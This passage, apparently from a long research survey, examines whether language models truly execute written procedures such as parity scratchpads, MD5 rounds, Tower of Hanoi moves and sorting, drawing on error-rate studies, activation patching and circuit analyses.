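| Correct final answers | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error | 89% | 28% |
| First errors that involve a wrong or swapped number or a skipped step | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Wrong results in which the model gave no readable answer | 28.8% | 43.1% |

The second and third rows cover the ten models that showed their steps in at least half of their outputs. Here too, inherited mistakes did not count as errors.

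A constant error rate would produce almost the same fall from 89% to 28%. With an accuracy of 96.5% at every step, a model would complete on average 90% of a 5-step procedure and 28% of a 95-step one before its first error. That 28% is about 27 steps, compared with four or five in the short procedures. This is only a rough check, because the ten models differ widely in accuracy. The measure also ends at the first error, so it cannot detect self-conditioning.

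Longer procedures were harder partly because repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰. Accuracy was also about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell less with length, from 60% for 5 to 15 steps to 34% for 85 to 95 steps. Some errors were due to loose rounding. Raising the error tolerance from 0.1% to 1% increased the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error from 52% to 85%.

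The team also varied how far back a step could reach for its numbers. According to the main text, raising the limit from one step back to seven cut average accuracy by 23.85 percentage points. An appendix shows a smaller drop, from 32.4% to 22.1%, among outputs with visible steps. In those outputs, using the wrong number accounted for about 15% of first errors when steps could reach only the previous result, and for 22% to 26% when they could reach further back. Every value has a unique name, such as *S*₄₁, which the model can match like one of the markers that Ebrahimi and colleagues put beside each bit, but these names evidently do not make the look-up fully reliable.

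Many models also stopped before the end. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 54 for Qwen3-4B. But stopping early was the first error in less than 4% of outputs for every model except Sarvam-30B, at 13%. In most failed runs, the model had already miscalculated, skipped a step or read the wrong value.

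A flaw in the prompt makes the headline figures harder to interpret. The prompt told the models to show every step but also to output only the final answer, and the team scored the first answer that appeared. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote out its steps in only 15.5% of cases, so its score mostly reflects answers given without visible steps.

The larger models were much better than the average on the easier problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.8% of answers right on a set of 2,000 easier procedures, and every written step was correct in 99.3% of them. These procedures started from numbers between 0 and 1, used results from only one step back, and involved either addition alone or all four operations. Across the whole test, the model scored 57%. A general inability to follow a list of instructions cannot explain both results.

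### A correct update after the wrong command

At each step of a procedure, a model has to find the next instruction and apply it. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) separates these two tasks in a language model trained to simulate Python programs. Such a model, called a code world model, writes out each command the program would execute, followed by the current values of all the variables.

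The test programs repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables, which makes them a version of the S5 problem that Kraus and colleagues used. With three variables, a command such as *a, b, c = b, c, a* would turn the values 6, 7, 8 into 7, 8, 6. The programs had 8 to 128 commands. Accuracy on the final values fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 commands.

Most failures began when the model wrote the wrong next command. Every later set of values was then wrong, even if the model applied each command correctly. In a second test, Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step, so the model only had to write the values. The model got the final values right in 90% of programs with 128 commands. If the errors were independent, this works out to about one wrong update in 1,200.

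The program was in the prompt, so the model could write the next command by finding the right line and copying it. This is an addressing problem, like finding the next bit in the parity scratchpad. Similarly, Ebrahimi and colleagues had found that small models could update the parity over long strings once they no longer had to search for the bit. Rahmani did not investigate why the model lost its place. Repeated commands are one possible cause, because there are only 120 ways to rearrange five values. If each rearrangement is equally likely, a program of 64 commands contains about 17 pairs of identical lines on average, and a model that finds its place by matching the last command could continue from the wrong line.

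GPT-5 also became less accurate on longer versions of these programs. Rahmani did not repeat the inserted-command test on GPT-5, so its errors might have a different cause.

The code world model was also bad at some updates. In tests with five nested functions, it was right every time on seven kinds of data, including lists, sets and numbers, with ten programs of each kind. On text strings it was right only 25% of the time. Rahmani had selected string functions that the model could apply one at a time with 95% accuracy on average, so a constant error rate would have given about 79% for five in a row. Accuracy was probably lower because the same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours, so one function can leave a string in a form that makes the next function harder to apply. Accuracy then falls faster than *pⁿ*, even without a wrong command.

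### 196 tool calls and a recurring skip

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a longer chain of dependent steps by having gpt-oss-120b compute MD5. This algorithm turns a text into a fixed-length code called a digest, and one wrong intermediate value almost always changes the digest. The inputs were strings whose digests the model was unlikely to have memorized, so it couldn't skip the calculation.

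MD5 keeps four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which can be as large as about 4.3 billion, and updates them in 64 rounds. In each round, the model made three calls to exact software tools: one for the round's constants, one for an intermediate value and one for the new number. It then had to move the four numbers around as follows:

(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) ← (*d*, new number, *b*, *c*).

Two calls at the start and two at the end brought the total to 196. The tools did all the difficult arithmetic, so the model only had to call them in the right order and carry the numbers from one call to the next.

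The team logged 105 sessions through the hosting company Fireworks. The model produced a digest in 34 of them, and 21 of those digests were correct, which is 62% of the completed runs but only 20% of all sessions. The other 71 sessions produced no digest because the model went into a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned a test run during development. Including the abandoned runs makes 20% too low an estimate of reliability, but 62% excludes the loops and early stops, which were one of the main ways the model failed. Through another hosting company, Groq, the model completed only 2 of 73 sessions, and both digests were wrong.

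Pai and Xian trace part of this difference to the model's written reasoning, which some hosting systems pass back to the model at the next call and others discard. When they removed it, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's visible replies did not help. Nearly half of the 71 Fireworks sessions without a digest also ended within the first 24 calls. In the running-sum task, however, models without written reasoning did better when earlier turns were deleted, so the effect of earlier text depends on the model and the task.

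Failed runs often began with a mistake in moving the four numbers around, which fits a model that executes a procedure and sometimes slips. Skipping a whole block of rounds does not fit. In seven long runs, all of which failed, the model went straight from round 39 to round 48. MD5 has four groups of 16 rounds, and the skipped rounds, 40 to 47, are exactly the second half of the third group. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second group.

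Independent errors would not keep occurring in the same place. The model also wrote the round number in its tool calls, so after round 39 it only had to add one. Pai and Xian suggest that it "rounds off" the second half of a group, and that the skip may be characteristic of this model. Whatever the cause, the model chose the next step in these runs based on something other than the stated loop.

In another version of the experiment, a second copy of the model replaced the exact tools and took a majority vote over three attempts at each calculation. Most of the remaining failures still came from the first copy, which carried the numbers between calls. Correcting every calculation did not fix a run in which the first copy had already made a mistake.

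### The Towers of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how to interpret such failures in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of models that write out their reasoning collapsed completely on large puzzles, and concluded that the models "fail to use explicit algorithms".

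One experiment put the solution algorithm in the prompt. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary (2025) says the models failed at about the same points as they did without it, and ITPro reports that accuracy still fell to zero. In remarks published in Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles*, Mirzadeh cited this result as a sign that the problem went beyond solving the puzzle. The result rules out ignorance of the algorithm as the only cause. But a low score on complete solutions doesn't distinguish between a model that never applied the algorithm and one that applied it correctly for 200 moves and then made a mistake.

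Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were cutting their answers short. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to a 12-disk puzzle. Most models failed before nine disks, well within that limit, but some outputs included remarks about stopping to avoid excessive length. In a small test with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct program to print the solution. This shows that they could state the algorithm, which was not in doubt when the prompt supplied it, but leaves open whether they could carry it out by hand.

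Goedecke's related explanation is that beyond a certain length the models stop working through the moves and switch to looking for a shortcut. The abstract by Shojaee and colleagues partly supports both replies. It reports that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, up to a point, and then wrote less, although they had tokens to spare.

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and the model still failed from around eight disks.

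Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and asked for one move per prompt. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier text. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the next move and the resulting position, and a program copied both into the next prompt. The model's error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

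To remove the remaining errors, the program asked for several answers to each step and accepted the first one that was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer. With a required lead of *k* votes, the chance of accepting the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. The system solved a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Without voting, the same error rate would have caused about a thousand mistakes.

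The calculation assumes that separate attempts fail independently, which was not quite true. A few steps were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The error rate also rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, so the program discarded very long or badly formatted answers and asked again.

This is the best evidence that a pretrained model can apply a supplied rule at any stage of a long run, with only rare slips. It also suggests that much of the difficulty in the original test came from producing the moves in one continuous text. The comparison with Gemini is less clear, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues apparently did not supply the algorithm, and Meyerson and colleagues also used voting. But the program tracked the model's place and gave every step a short, clean prompt, much as PENCIL did for Xu and colleagues, so the success is little evidence of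 whether a model can keep its own place over a million steps.

### Where current models stand

None of these execution tests included the strongest closed models of late 2026. GPT-5's result on the running sum dates from September 2025, so it probably doesn't show the limit of current models. The low averages reported by Panda and colleagues come from open models, several of them small.

The nearest recent result concerns a different skill. In one task from *StepBench* (October 2026), models must put the steps of a real-world procedure in the right order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order in 86.8% of procedures with two steps but only 33.1% of those with nine or more. The lower figure is still far above chance, since nine steps can be arranged in 362,880 ways. A score that gives credit for partly correct orders fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6. Some answers marked wrong may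 also have been valid, because certain steps can be swapped without harm.

Longer procedures did not make every task harder. When models had to detect an incorrect step, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, improved from 68.5% accuracy on procedures with four steps to 80.3% on those with nine or more. The much smaller Qwen3-4B dropped from 51.1% accuracy with three steps to 42.5% with seven or eight. The longer procedures also differed in content, so *StepBench* does not attribute these changes to length alone.

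## What happens inside the model at each written step

The rival explanations disagree first about how a model produces each written step. A model executes a procedure only if it gets each new entry by applying the rule to the items the procedure specifies, including earlier entries. But it could produce the same entry another way, and at the trained lengths the text would look the same.

An experimenter can use parity to test whether a model computes each written step from the previous one or recomputes it from the input. For the input 1 1 0 1 1, the correct scratchpad is 1 0 0 1 0. Suppose the experimenter changes the fourth parity from 1 to 0 and lets the model write the fifth. A model that follows the stated rule combines the altered 0 with the fifth input bit, 1, and writes 1. A model that counts the ones among the first five input bits still writes 0.

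### Ways to interfere with a running model

Editing the text this way requires no access to the network. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate text, such as adding up the scores in a marking scheme, so every edit has one predicted result. The prediction matters because an edit can also change the answer by disrupting the model, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the model applied the rule to the new value.

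Other methods intervene inside the network. In an ablation, the experimenter removes the output of a layer or head and sees what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a different input, copies some of its internal vectors and inserts them at the same place in the original run. The experimenter can also override a head's attention weights so that the head reads a chosen token. Attention maps and classifiers trained on internal vectors don't change the network's computation, and they can pick up information that the network never uses.

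### Changing a number that the model has written

In a counting experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the written count with random numbers. The models still added one to the latest number, both within and beyond the trained lengths. However, models trained on short counts often failed to stop at the end number in long sequences, and sometimes stopped too early.

Because the earlier numbers were random, the model could only have got the next number from the latest one. So in this task each written step depends on the one before it, as the rule requires, and at greater lengths the model fails at deciding when to stop.

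In long multiplication, a model has more ways to bypass the written steps. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing out every digit and carry. They then changed one written value at random, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, for example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4. The next digit should change from 5 to 7, because 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451.

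The final result matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. About half of the failures came from shortcuts, mostly in multiplication by 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, for example, the model adjusted the next digit after a changed carry, but then copied 7967 into the result instead of using the digits and carries it had written out. In another 767 failures, the model added up the partial results incorrectly. It was nearly perfect on unaltered problems, so ordinary mistakes probably don't explain all of these.

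The same test succeeded more often on a path-finding problem in a grid of numbers, where each written value is the best total for reaching one cell and the next values depend on it. Zhu and colleagues edited only problems of sizes the model had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dependence holds on longer problems.

### Editing the words or the vectors

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares a text edit with activation patching on the same problems. Each prompt listed facts about made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name on the way. For every step, the researchers prepared an alternative name that would lead to a known, different answer. They used only runs in which the model's original answer and format were correct.

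Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases when the written name was changed. Replacing the internal vectors at that name in one of the lower layers, without changing the text, produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. This method is called patching. Patching a random place instead produced it in about 11% of cases. Using patching to change the underlying fact in the prompt produced it in 83%, which is roughly the most that patching could achieve.

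Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, because a model may reread the altered text. But a scratchpad procedure requires rereading, so editing the text is a more direct test than patching. Patching may also understate the dependence, since the layers below the patch still process the original name.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps than Qwen3-4B did, and its dependence weakened as chains got longer. Its patching figure fell from 68% with two steps to 30% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Six steps is still a short procedure, and the training length for this task isn't known for either model. But the result shows that a model can write a correct chain while its answer depends only weakly on the vectors at each step.

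### A circuit for parity

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) traced how a two-layer transformer writes running parities. The model had one attention head per layer and used learned absolute position embeddings. They trained and tested it on strings of up to 32 bits.

In a string of *L* bits, the marker at the end of the input is at position *L* + 1, and the model predicts parity *t* from position *L* + *t*. The head in the first layer attends to the marker, which supplies the position *L* + 1. The small network after it can then calculate

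(*L* + *t*) − (*L* + 1) + 1 = *t*,

and the head in the second layer reads the bit at position *t*. The second layer's small network combines this bit with the last parity.

The trained model's attention maps matched this design and barely changed with the bit values. Another experiment showed that the look-up and the state update are separate parts. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy strings, then retrained only the small network in its second layer to compute parity. The model reached 100% accuracy using the attention it had learned for copying.

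This model computes each parity from the correct bit and the previous parity, but it finds that bit by subtracting one position from another, which RASP-L does not allow. On a string of 60 bits, the marker would also be at a later position than it ever was in training. A network can therefore follow the stated rule at every trained length and still find its input in a way that is likely to fail on longer strings.

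### Neurons for sixty states

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder state update in a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The model tracks five objects through a series of rearrangements and writes the new order after each one. The task uses only the 60 rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps, so there are also 60 possible states.

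The first experiment used activation patching to find the parts of the model that determine the next state. The small networks in the last few layers, at the position of the latest written state, mattered most. The final layer alone supplied 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

Individual units of these networks, called neurons, specialize in particular next states. A previous state and a rearrangement can be combined in 60 × 60 = 3,600 ways, and each next state results from 60 of these combinations. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues took the 60 combinations to which it contributed most and counted how many led to the same state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of the 60 led to it, compared with one expected by chance. In the final layer, 90% of neurons passed this fairly lenient test, and about 15% matched a state perfectly. The network groups different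 combinations by the state they produce, as a table of the rule would.

The researchers also put false states into the scratchpad. Changing any state before the latest one hardly affected the next prediction. Changing the latest state reduced accuracy to 1.7%, measured against the state that would have been correct without the change. The model therefore relies on the latest written state. Random guessing among 60 states would give the same accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the model applied the rule to the false state. The specialized neurons are better evidence that it did.

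A model need not depend on the written state in this way. When the researchers included false latest states in the training data, accuracy after such a change rose to 0.896. The model had learned to recover the true state from its internal vectors at the preceding token, where it had just computed that state. When they blocked the final layer's access to that token, a classifier could no longer find the correct next state in the model's vectors. The same block made little difference in the model trained on clean text, although both models write the same states when nobody alters the text.

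### The same neurons on longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without position encodings on inputs longer than any in its training. The table gives the share of scratchpads that were entirely correct.

| Rearrangements | Correct scratchpads |
|---|---|
| 20 (longest in training) | 99% |
| 21 | 98% |
| 22 | 87% |
| 23 | 53% |
| 24 | 24% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 30 | 0% |

Occasional independent errors cannot cause such a large drop in accuracy. If the error rate per step had stayed the same as at 20 steps, about 98.5% of 30-step scratchpads would have been correct.

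The wrong neurons began to respond once the number of steps exceeded the maximum in training. This resembles the attribution maps of Ebrahimi and colleagues, in which the line for the current bit became scrambled after the 20th output. The neurons can select the right state only if attention brings them the right rearrangement, so a failed look-up would produce the same pattern. Supplying the correct rearrangement at the late steps would have shown whether the update itself still worked, but the researchers did not do this. On inputs only slightly longer than those in training, the right neurons became active again in the last few steps, and it is unclear why.

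### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

The models above differ in their task or training data, but *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, by Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, shows that different mechanisms can arise even when both are the same. The model receives 16 different whole numbers in random order and writes them from smallest to largest. After writing 40, for instance, it must find the smallest number in the input that is greater than 40. It has no separate scratchpad, because the sorted list records its progress.

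The transformers had two layers, one head per layer and no position encoding. They differed only in the random starting values of their parameters, and the researchers trained each one until its loss was close to zero. All of them sorted lists of 16 perfectly. But when the researchers removed the attention in the second layer, some models still sorted every list, while the others got almost none right. Removing the attention in the first layer made all of them fail.

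Gatmiry and colleagues call models that need only one attention layer "single-stage" and the others "two-stage". The two-stage models, trained only on lists of 16, sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but the single-stage models did not. On random lists of the trained length, the outputs of the two kinds of model were indistinguishable.

The difference lies in numbers that are close together. Let *N* be the largest number allowed and *K* the length of the list. The average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

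(*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1),

and the expected share of gaps that equal 1 is *K*/*N*. Longer lists drawn from the same range are therefore more crowded:

| Length of list (*N* = 256) | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A single-stage model spreads its attention over several numbers just above the current one, and later parts of the network pick out the right one. This works when the candidates are far apart. At the trained length, about 3.6 numbers received noticeable attention in a single-stage model, compared with 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage model. At eight times that length, 8.7 numbers received noticeable attention in the first layer of single-stage models, compared with 3.1 in two-stage models.

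Numbers that are close together in value can cause errors even in short lists. Single-stage models could not reliably sort short lists of consecutive numbers. Such lists almost never occur at random, so the models' perfect scores did not reveal the weakness. The models therefore fail on long lists partly because closely spaced numbers, which were rare in training, become common as lists grow.

### Redirecting attention

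Two-stage models use the second layer's attention mainly for gaps larger than 1. Without it, they failed on whole lists, but most still found the next number every time when the gap was 1.

To test this, the researchers forced the attention of 23 two-stage models onto a number of their choice, which they call hijacking, and recorded how often the model then wrote that number. In one version, they redirected the first layer's attention but kept the change from reaching the second layer's attention. In the other, they redirected the second layer's attention. Hijacking the second layer succeeded almost every time at all gap sizes. Hijacking the first layer could work at small gaps, though results varied greatly between models, and it lost its effect as the gap grew.

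At medium gaps, the first layer seems to help the second by setting an upper limit on the range it has to search. When the current number was 250 and the researchers moved the first layer's attention to higher and higher numbers, the second layer's attention moved up too. It usually stayed between 250 and the first layer's target, but levelled off at about 300. In ordinary runs, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

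Small changes in the size of a model's starting parameters can change which of the two solutions it learns. When both layers started with parameters of the same typical size, 26% of models learned the two-stage solution. Making the second layer's starting values 30% larger raised this to 100%, while making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. This sensitivity may explain some of the variation between training runs in the experiments on marked addition, though nobody has looked for the same two solutions there.

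The weakness of single-stage models is also specific to this small architecture. With two heads per layer, single-stage models sorted longer lists too, so relying on one attention layer is not necessarily a flaw or a shortcut.

### When the simpler solution does better

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer models to find the smallest number in a list, which is the first step of sorting. The training lists again had 16 numbers, and again some models needed the second layer's attention and others didn't. Unlike in sorting, the models that didn't need it did better on longer lists.

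Two-stage models made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage models handled these lists better but did worse on some lists with repeated numbers. Repeated numbers cause a form of attention dilution. The minimum gets more attention than *n* copies of the next-smallest number combined only if its attention score is higher by more than ln *n*. One hypothesis is that the second layer helps a model achieve this lead.

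In a third task, the model repeatedly subtracted the largest coin that fitted into the remaining sum. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but the link was weaker than in sorting, and the models did not form two distinct groups. Whether a mechanism works on longer inputs thus depends on which inputs it handles badly and whether those become more common with length.

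### Recovering a program from the weights

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights of small trained transformers implement short programs by trying to extract those programs. They first rewrote each network as an enormous program in a dialect of RASP. They then removed every part that hardly affected the predictions and, where possible, replaced learned functions with simple operations such as "find the same symbol". They counted the resulting program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions matched the network's at every position scored in training.

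The method often produced a short, readable program for models that worked on longer inputs. One program found the majority symbol by counting, another copied a string with an induction head, and a third tracked open brackets. The method did not produce a usable program for models that failed on longer inputs.

This is the most direct evidence that success at greater lengths is associated with a simple internal procedure. The method replaces a normalization step in the network with a simpler one, and Huang and colleagues found that this replacement tended to work for the models that generalized. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model for which the replacement doesn't work might still follow a procedure that the method cannot express.

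### Traces from the wrong maze

A written procedure can even improve a model's answers when it has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. Before the path, the models wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

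*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the distance from the start and *h* an estimate of the distance to the goal. A checking program replayed each trace and rejected it if any operation was illegal or if the trace led to a different path.

For one group of models, the researchers paired each maze in the training data with a different maze's trace. The table shows the results on new mazes of the same type.

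| Training text | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | none written |
| Trace of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Trace of another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on swapped traces cannot have found its path by following the search it wrote. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the network more computation before it answered, but the experiment doesn't identify the reason.

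The model trained on correct traces may still have used them. Correct traces lead directly to the path, whereas swapped traces contain no information about the maze, so training doesn't reward using them. A further experiment suggests that models do use traces when the traces are usually relevant. Swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose again as the share approached 100%. This would happen if occasional swapped traces mislead a model that uses traces, while a model trained only on swapped traces learns to ignore them. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this directly by editing the traces of a model trained on correct ones.

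They trained such a model on a smaller set of mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on longer problems.

| Length of the correct trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–3,500 tokens | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the longest problems, nearly half of the correct paths came after an invalid trace. One illegal operation among hundreds makes a trace invalid, and it may not affect the path. But if errors were equally likely at every token, about 78% of the traces in the last row would still have been valid. The written search therefore became less reliable beyond the trained lengths, even when the model found a correct path.

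## Does failure on longer inputs show that the steps were never executed?

Researchers often take a collapse on longer inputs as a sign that a model never learned the procedure it was writing out. Cho and colleagues call it evidence that language models "do not genuinely understand the structure of a given task". In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that a model that has learned the rule for addition should keep adding correctly beyond the lengths it trained on, or get gradually worse as it runs short of memory or numerical precision. If it collapses suddenly, they think it probably learned regularities of the training data instead.

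Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Whoever executes a procedure applies the same rule at any length until some resource, such as memory or time, runs out.
2. The model fails just past the longest inputs in its training.
3. No resource ran out at that point.
4. Therefore the model was not executing the procedure.

The conclusion also covers short inputs, where the written steps were correct. This is a reason for caution, because whether a model applied the stated rule to the right items at a given step does not depend on what happens on other inputs. The parity circuit that Cabannes and colleagues traced reads the correct bit and the previous parity at every trained length, although its way of finding the bit would probably break on longer strings. One can deny that it executes the steps on a short string only by defining "execute" to require that the steps work at any length, as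 premise 1 does.

### A clerk on a very wide page

Suppose a clerk who adds long numbers by hand never makes a mistake on a page with ten columns. On a page with eighty, the clerk sometimes reads digits from a neighbouring column by mistake, but still adds them correctly. Few people would conclude that the clerk can't add, or wasn't adding on the narrower page. A ruler laid along the column would prevent the errors by helping the clerk keep their place, not by helping with the arithmetic.

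*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) splits such a clerk's work into operations too simple to divide further, and limits where the clerk may look next. The next square on the paper must lie within a fixed distance of the squares the clerk has just looked at, or carry one of a limited stock of special marks. Long labels don't count as special marks. A reader can recognize a theorem number below 1,000 at a glance, but must check a number like 157767733443477 figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

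By this standard, the usual parity scratchpad leaves out part of the procedure. Flipping a bit is an elementary operation at every length, but going to the 37th bit is not. A person would get there by many small moves or by marking their place on the page. The scratchpad records the flips but not the place-keeping. Premise 1 therefore holds for the state update, but it holds for the whole procedure only if the ability to keep one's place counts as a resource that can run out. In that case, premise 3 is in doubt, because many models seem to lose their place just past the trained length.

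Linguists and psychologists describe the clerk's situation with Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and concludes that a single success or failure is not enough to show whether a model has a capacity. For example, a model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still show the capacity in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

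*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives an example closer to the wide page. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". If it miscounts the letters, the failure resembles a limit of perception more than one of reasoning. Rahmani found a similar obstacle in the code world model. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not occur in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so a model splitting the text at the separator cannot find it by matching tokens.

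The distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so a claim of hidden competence needs separate evidence. As with the ruler, one test is to remove the suspected obstacle without adding anything about the rule, ideally keeping the same model, and see whether the errors disappear. The interleaved and marked parity strings don't keep the model the same, because Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate one for each layout. Their success shows that such a network can learn an update that works on longer strings, but not that the network trained on the standard layout had learned one. Rahmani's inserted commands are a cleaner test, because the same trained model did far better on long programs once it no longer had to find the next command.

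### What a sudden collapse rules out

Premise 2 is true of many models. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on sums of up to 15 digits. It got every digit right in 94.4% of new sums at those lengths, but in only 0.1% of sums with 16 or 17 digits. A constant error rate per digit cannot explain this drop, because it would have left well over 80% of the longer sums correct.

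It is less certain that a sudden collapse means the model lacks the rule. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display has the rule for addition, yet it fails as soon as a sum exceeds eight digits. Something similar happens in transformers. Hu and colleagues restored a model's retrieval on longer texts just by sharpening its attention slightly. A collapse can therefore come from a missing rule, a failed look-up or attention spread over too many tokens.

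For large pretrained models, whose training lengths are mostly unknown, outsiders often cannot check premise 2 at all.

### Whether a resource ran out

Sometimes a model fails because it runs out of tokens. Rahmani had the code world model simulate 723 runs of short programs from HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per run. The model gave a wrong result in 4.5% of runs and hit the limit in another 4.1%, so nearly half of its failures were unfinished calculations.

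An untrained position vector is harder to classify. It could count as a missing resource, because the vector for position 41 contains nothing about parity or addition, and the same vector would serve any task. On that view, the network may have learned the steps but cannot read its input properly from position 41 onwards. The vector could also count as an unlearned part of the algorithm, because training has to set it, as it sets the parameters that compute the update, and the rest of the network must learn to use it.

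A reasonable way to tell whether a network lacked a resource or never learned the procedure is to look at what it takes to fix the failure. If the trained network works once engineers supply what was missing, it lacked a resource. This was the case with YaRN, which slows the rotations of a rotary encoding and restored retrieval on longer texts without retraining. But Zhou and colleagues' models still failed on plain addition and parity even when every position vector had been trained. They lacked a general method for using the vectors, and learning the procedure includes learning such a method.

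Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, describe a case where the gap is plainly in what the model learned. They trained a three-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers and had it write the answers backwards, without a separate scratchpad. They padded every number with zeros to five places, so 349 + 705 became 00349 + 00705. Training therefore included the vectors for the thousands place, but always together with a zero.

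Given 1349 + 2705, the model answered 1054, which is the correct sum of 349 and 705. The team compared its answers with a simple formula for all pairs of numbers below 10,000, and they agreed everywhere:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* mod 1000) + (*b* mod 1000),

where *a* mod 1000 means the last three digits of *a*. A multiplication model ignored the thousands digits in the same way and gave 128 × 256 = 32,768 as the answer to 3128 × 4256. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports the same pattern for addition in models with learned absolute positions: after training on *n*-digit sums, they add the last *n* digits and ignore the rest.

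No resource ran out here, so premise 3 is true, and so is premise 2. Yet the conclusion still seems wrong, or at least badly put. The model resembles an old adding machine with three columns of keys, which adds and carries correctly but has nowhere to enter a fourth digit. It computes an exact sum of part of the input. (The answers alone don't reveal whether it works column by column.)

### Four verdicts and what each predicts

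There are several possible reasons why a model writes correct steps for short inputs and wrong ones for long inputs. It may not have been executing the procedure, and instead got each entry some other way, for instance by recounting the ones each time. It may have applied the stated rule, but in a form limited to the positions it trained on. It may update the state correctly at every length but look up the wrong item. Or it may execute everything correctly apart from occasional slips.

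For the parity scratchpad, these verdicts lead to different predictions:

| Verdict | Each bit placed next to its parity | Matching markers supplied | Early steps of a long string | Error rate from step to step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No execution | still fails | still fails | correct while the pattern stays in its trained range | jumps where the pattern leaves that range |
| Rule limited to trained positions | fails past those positions | fails past those positions | correct | jumps at the first untrained position |
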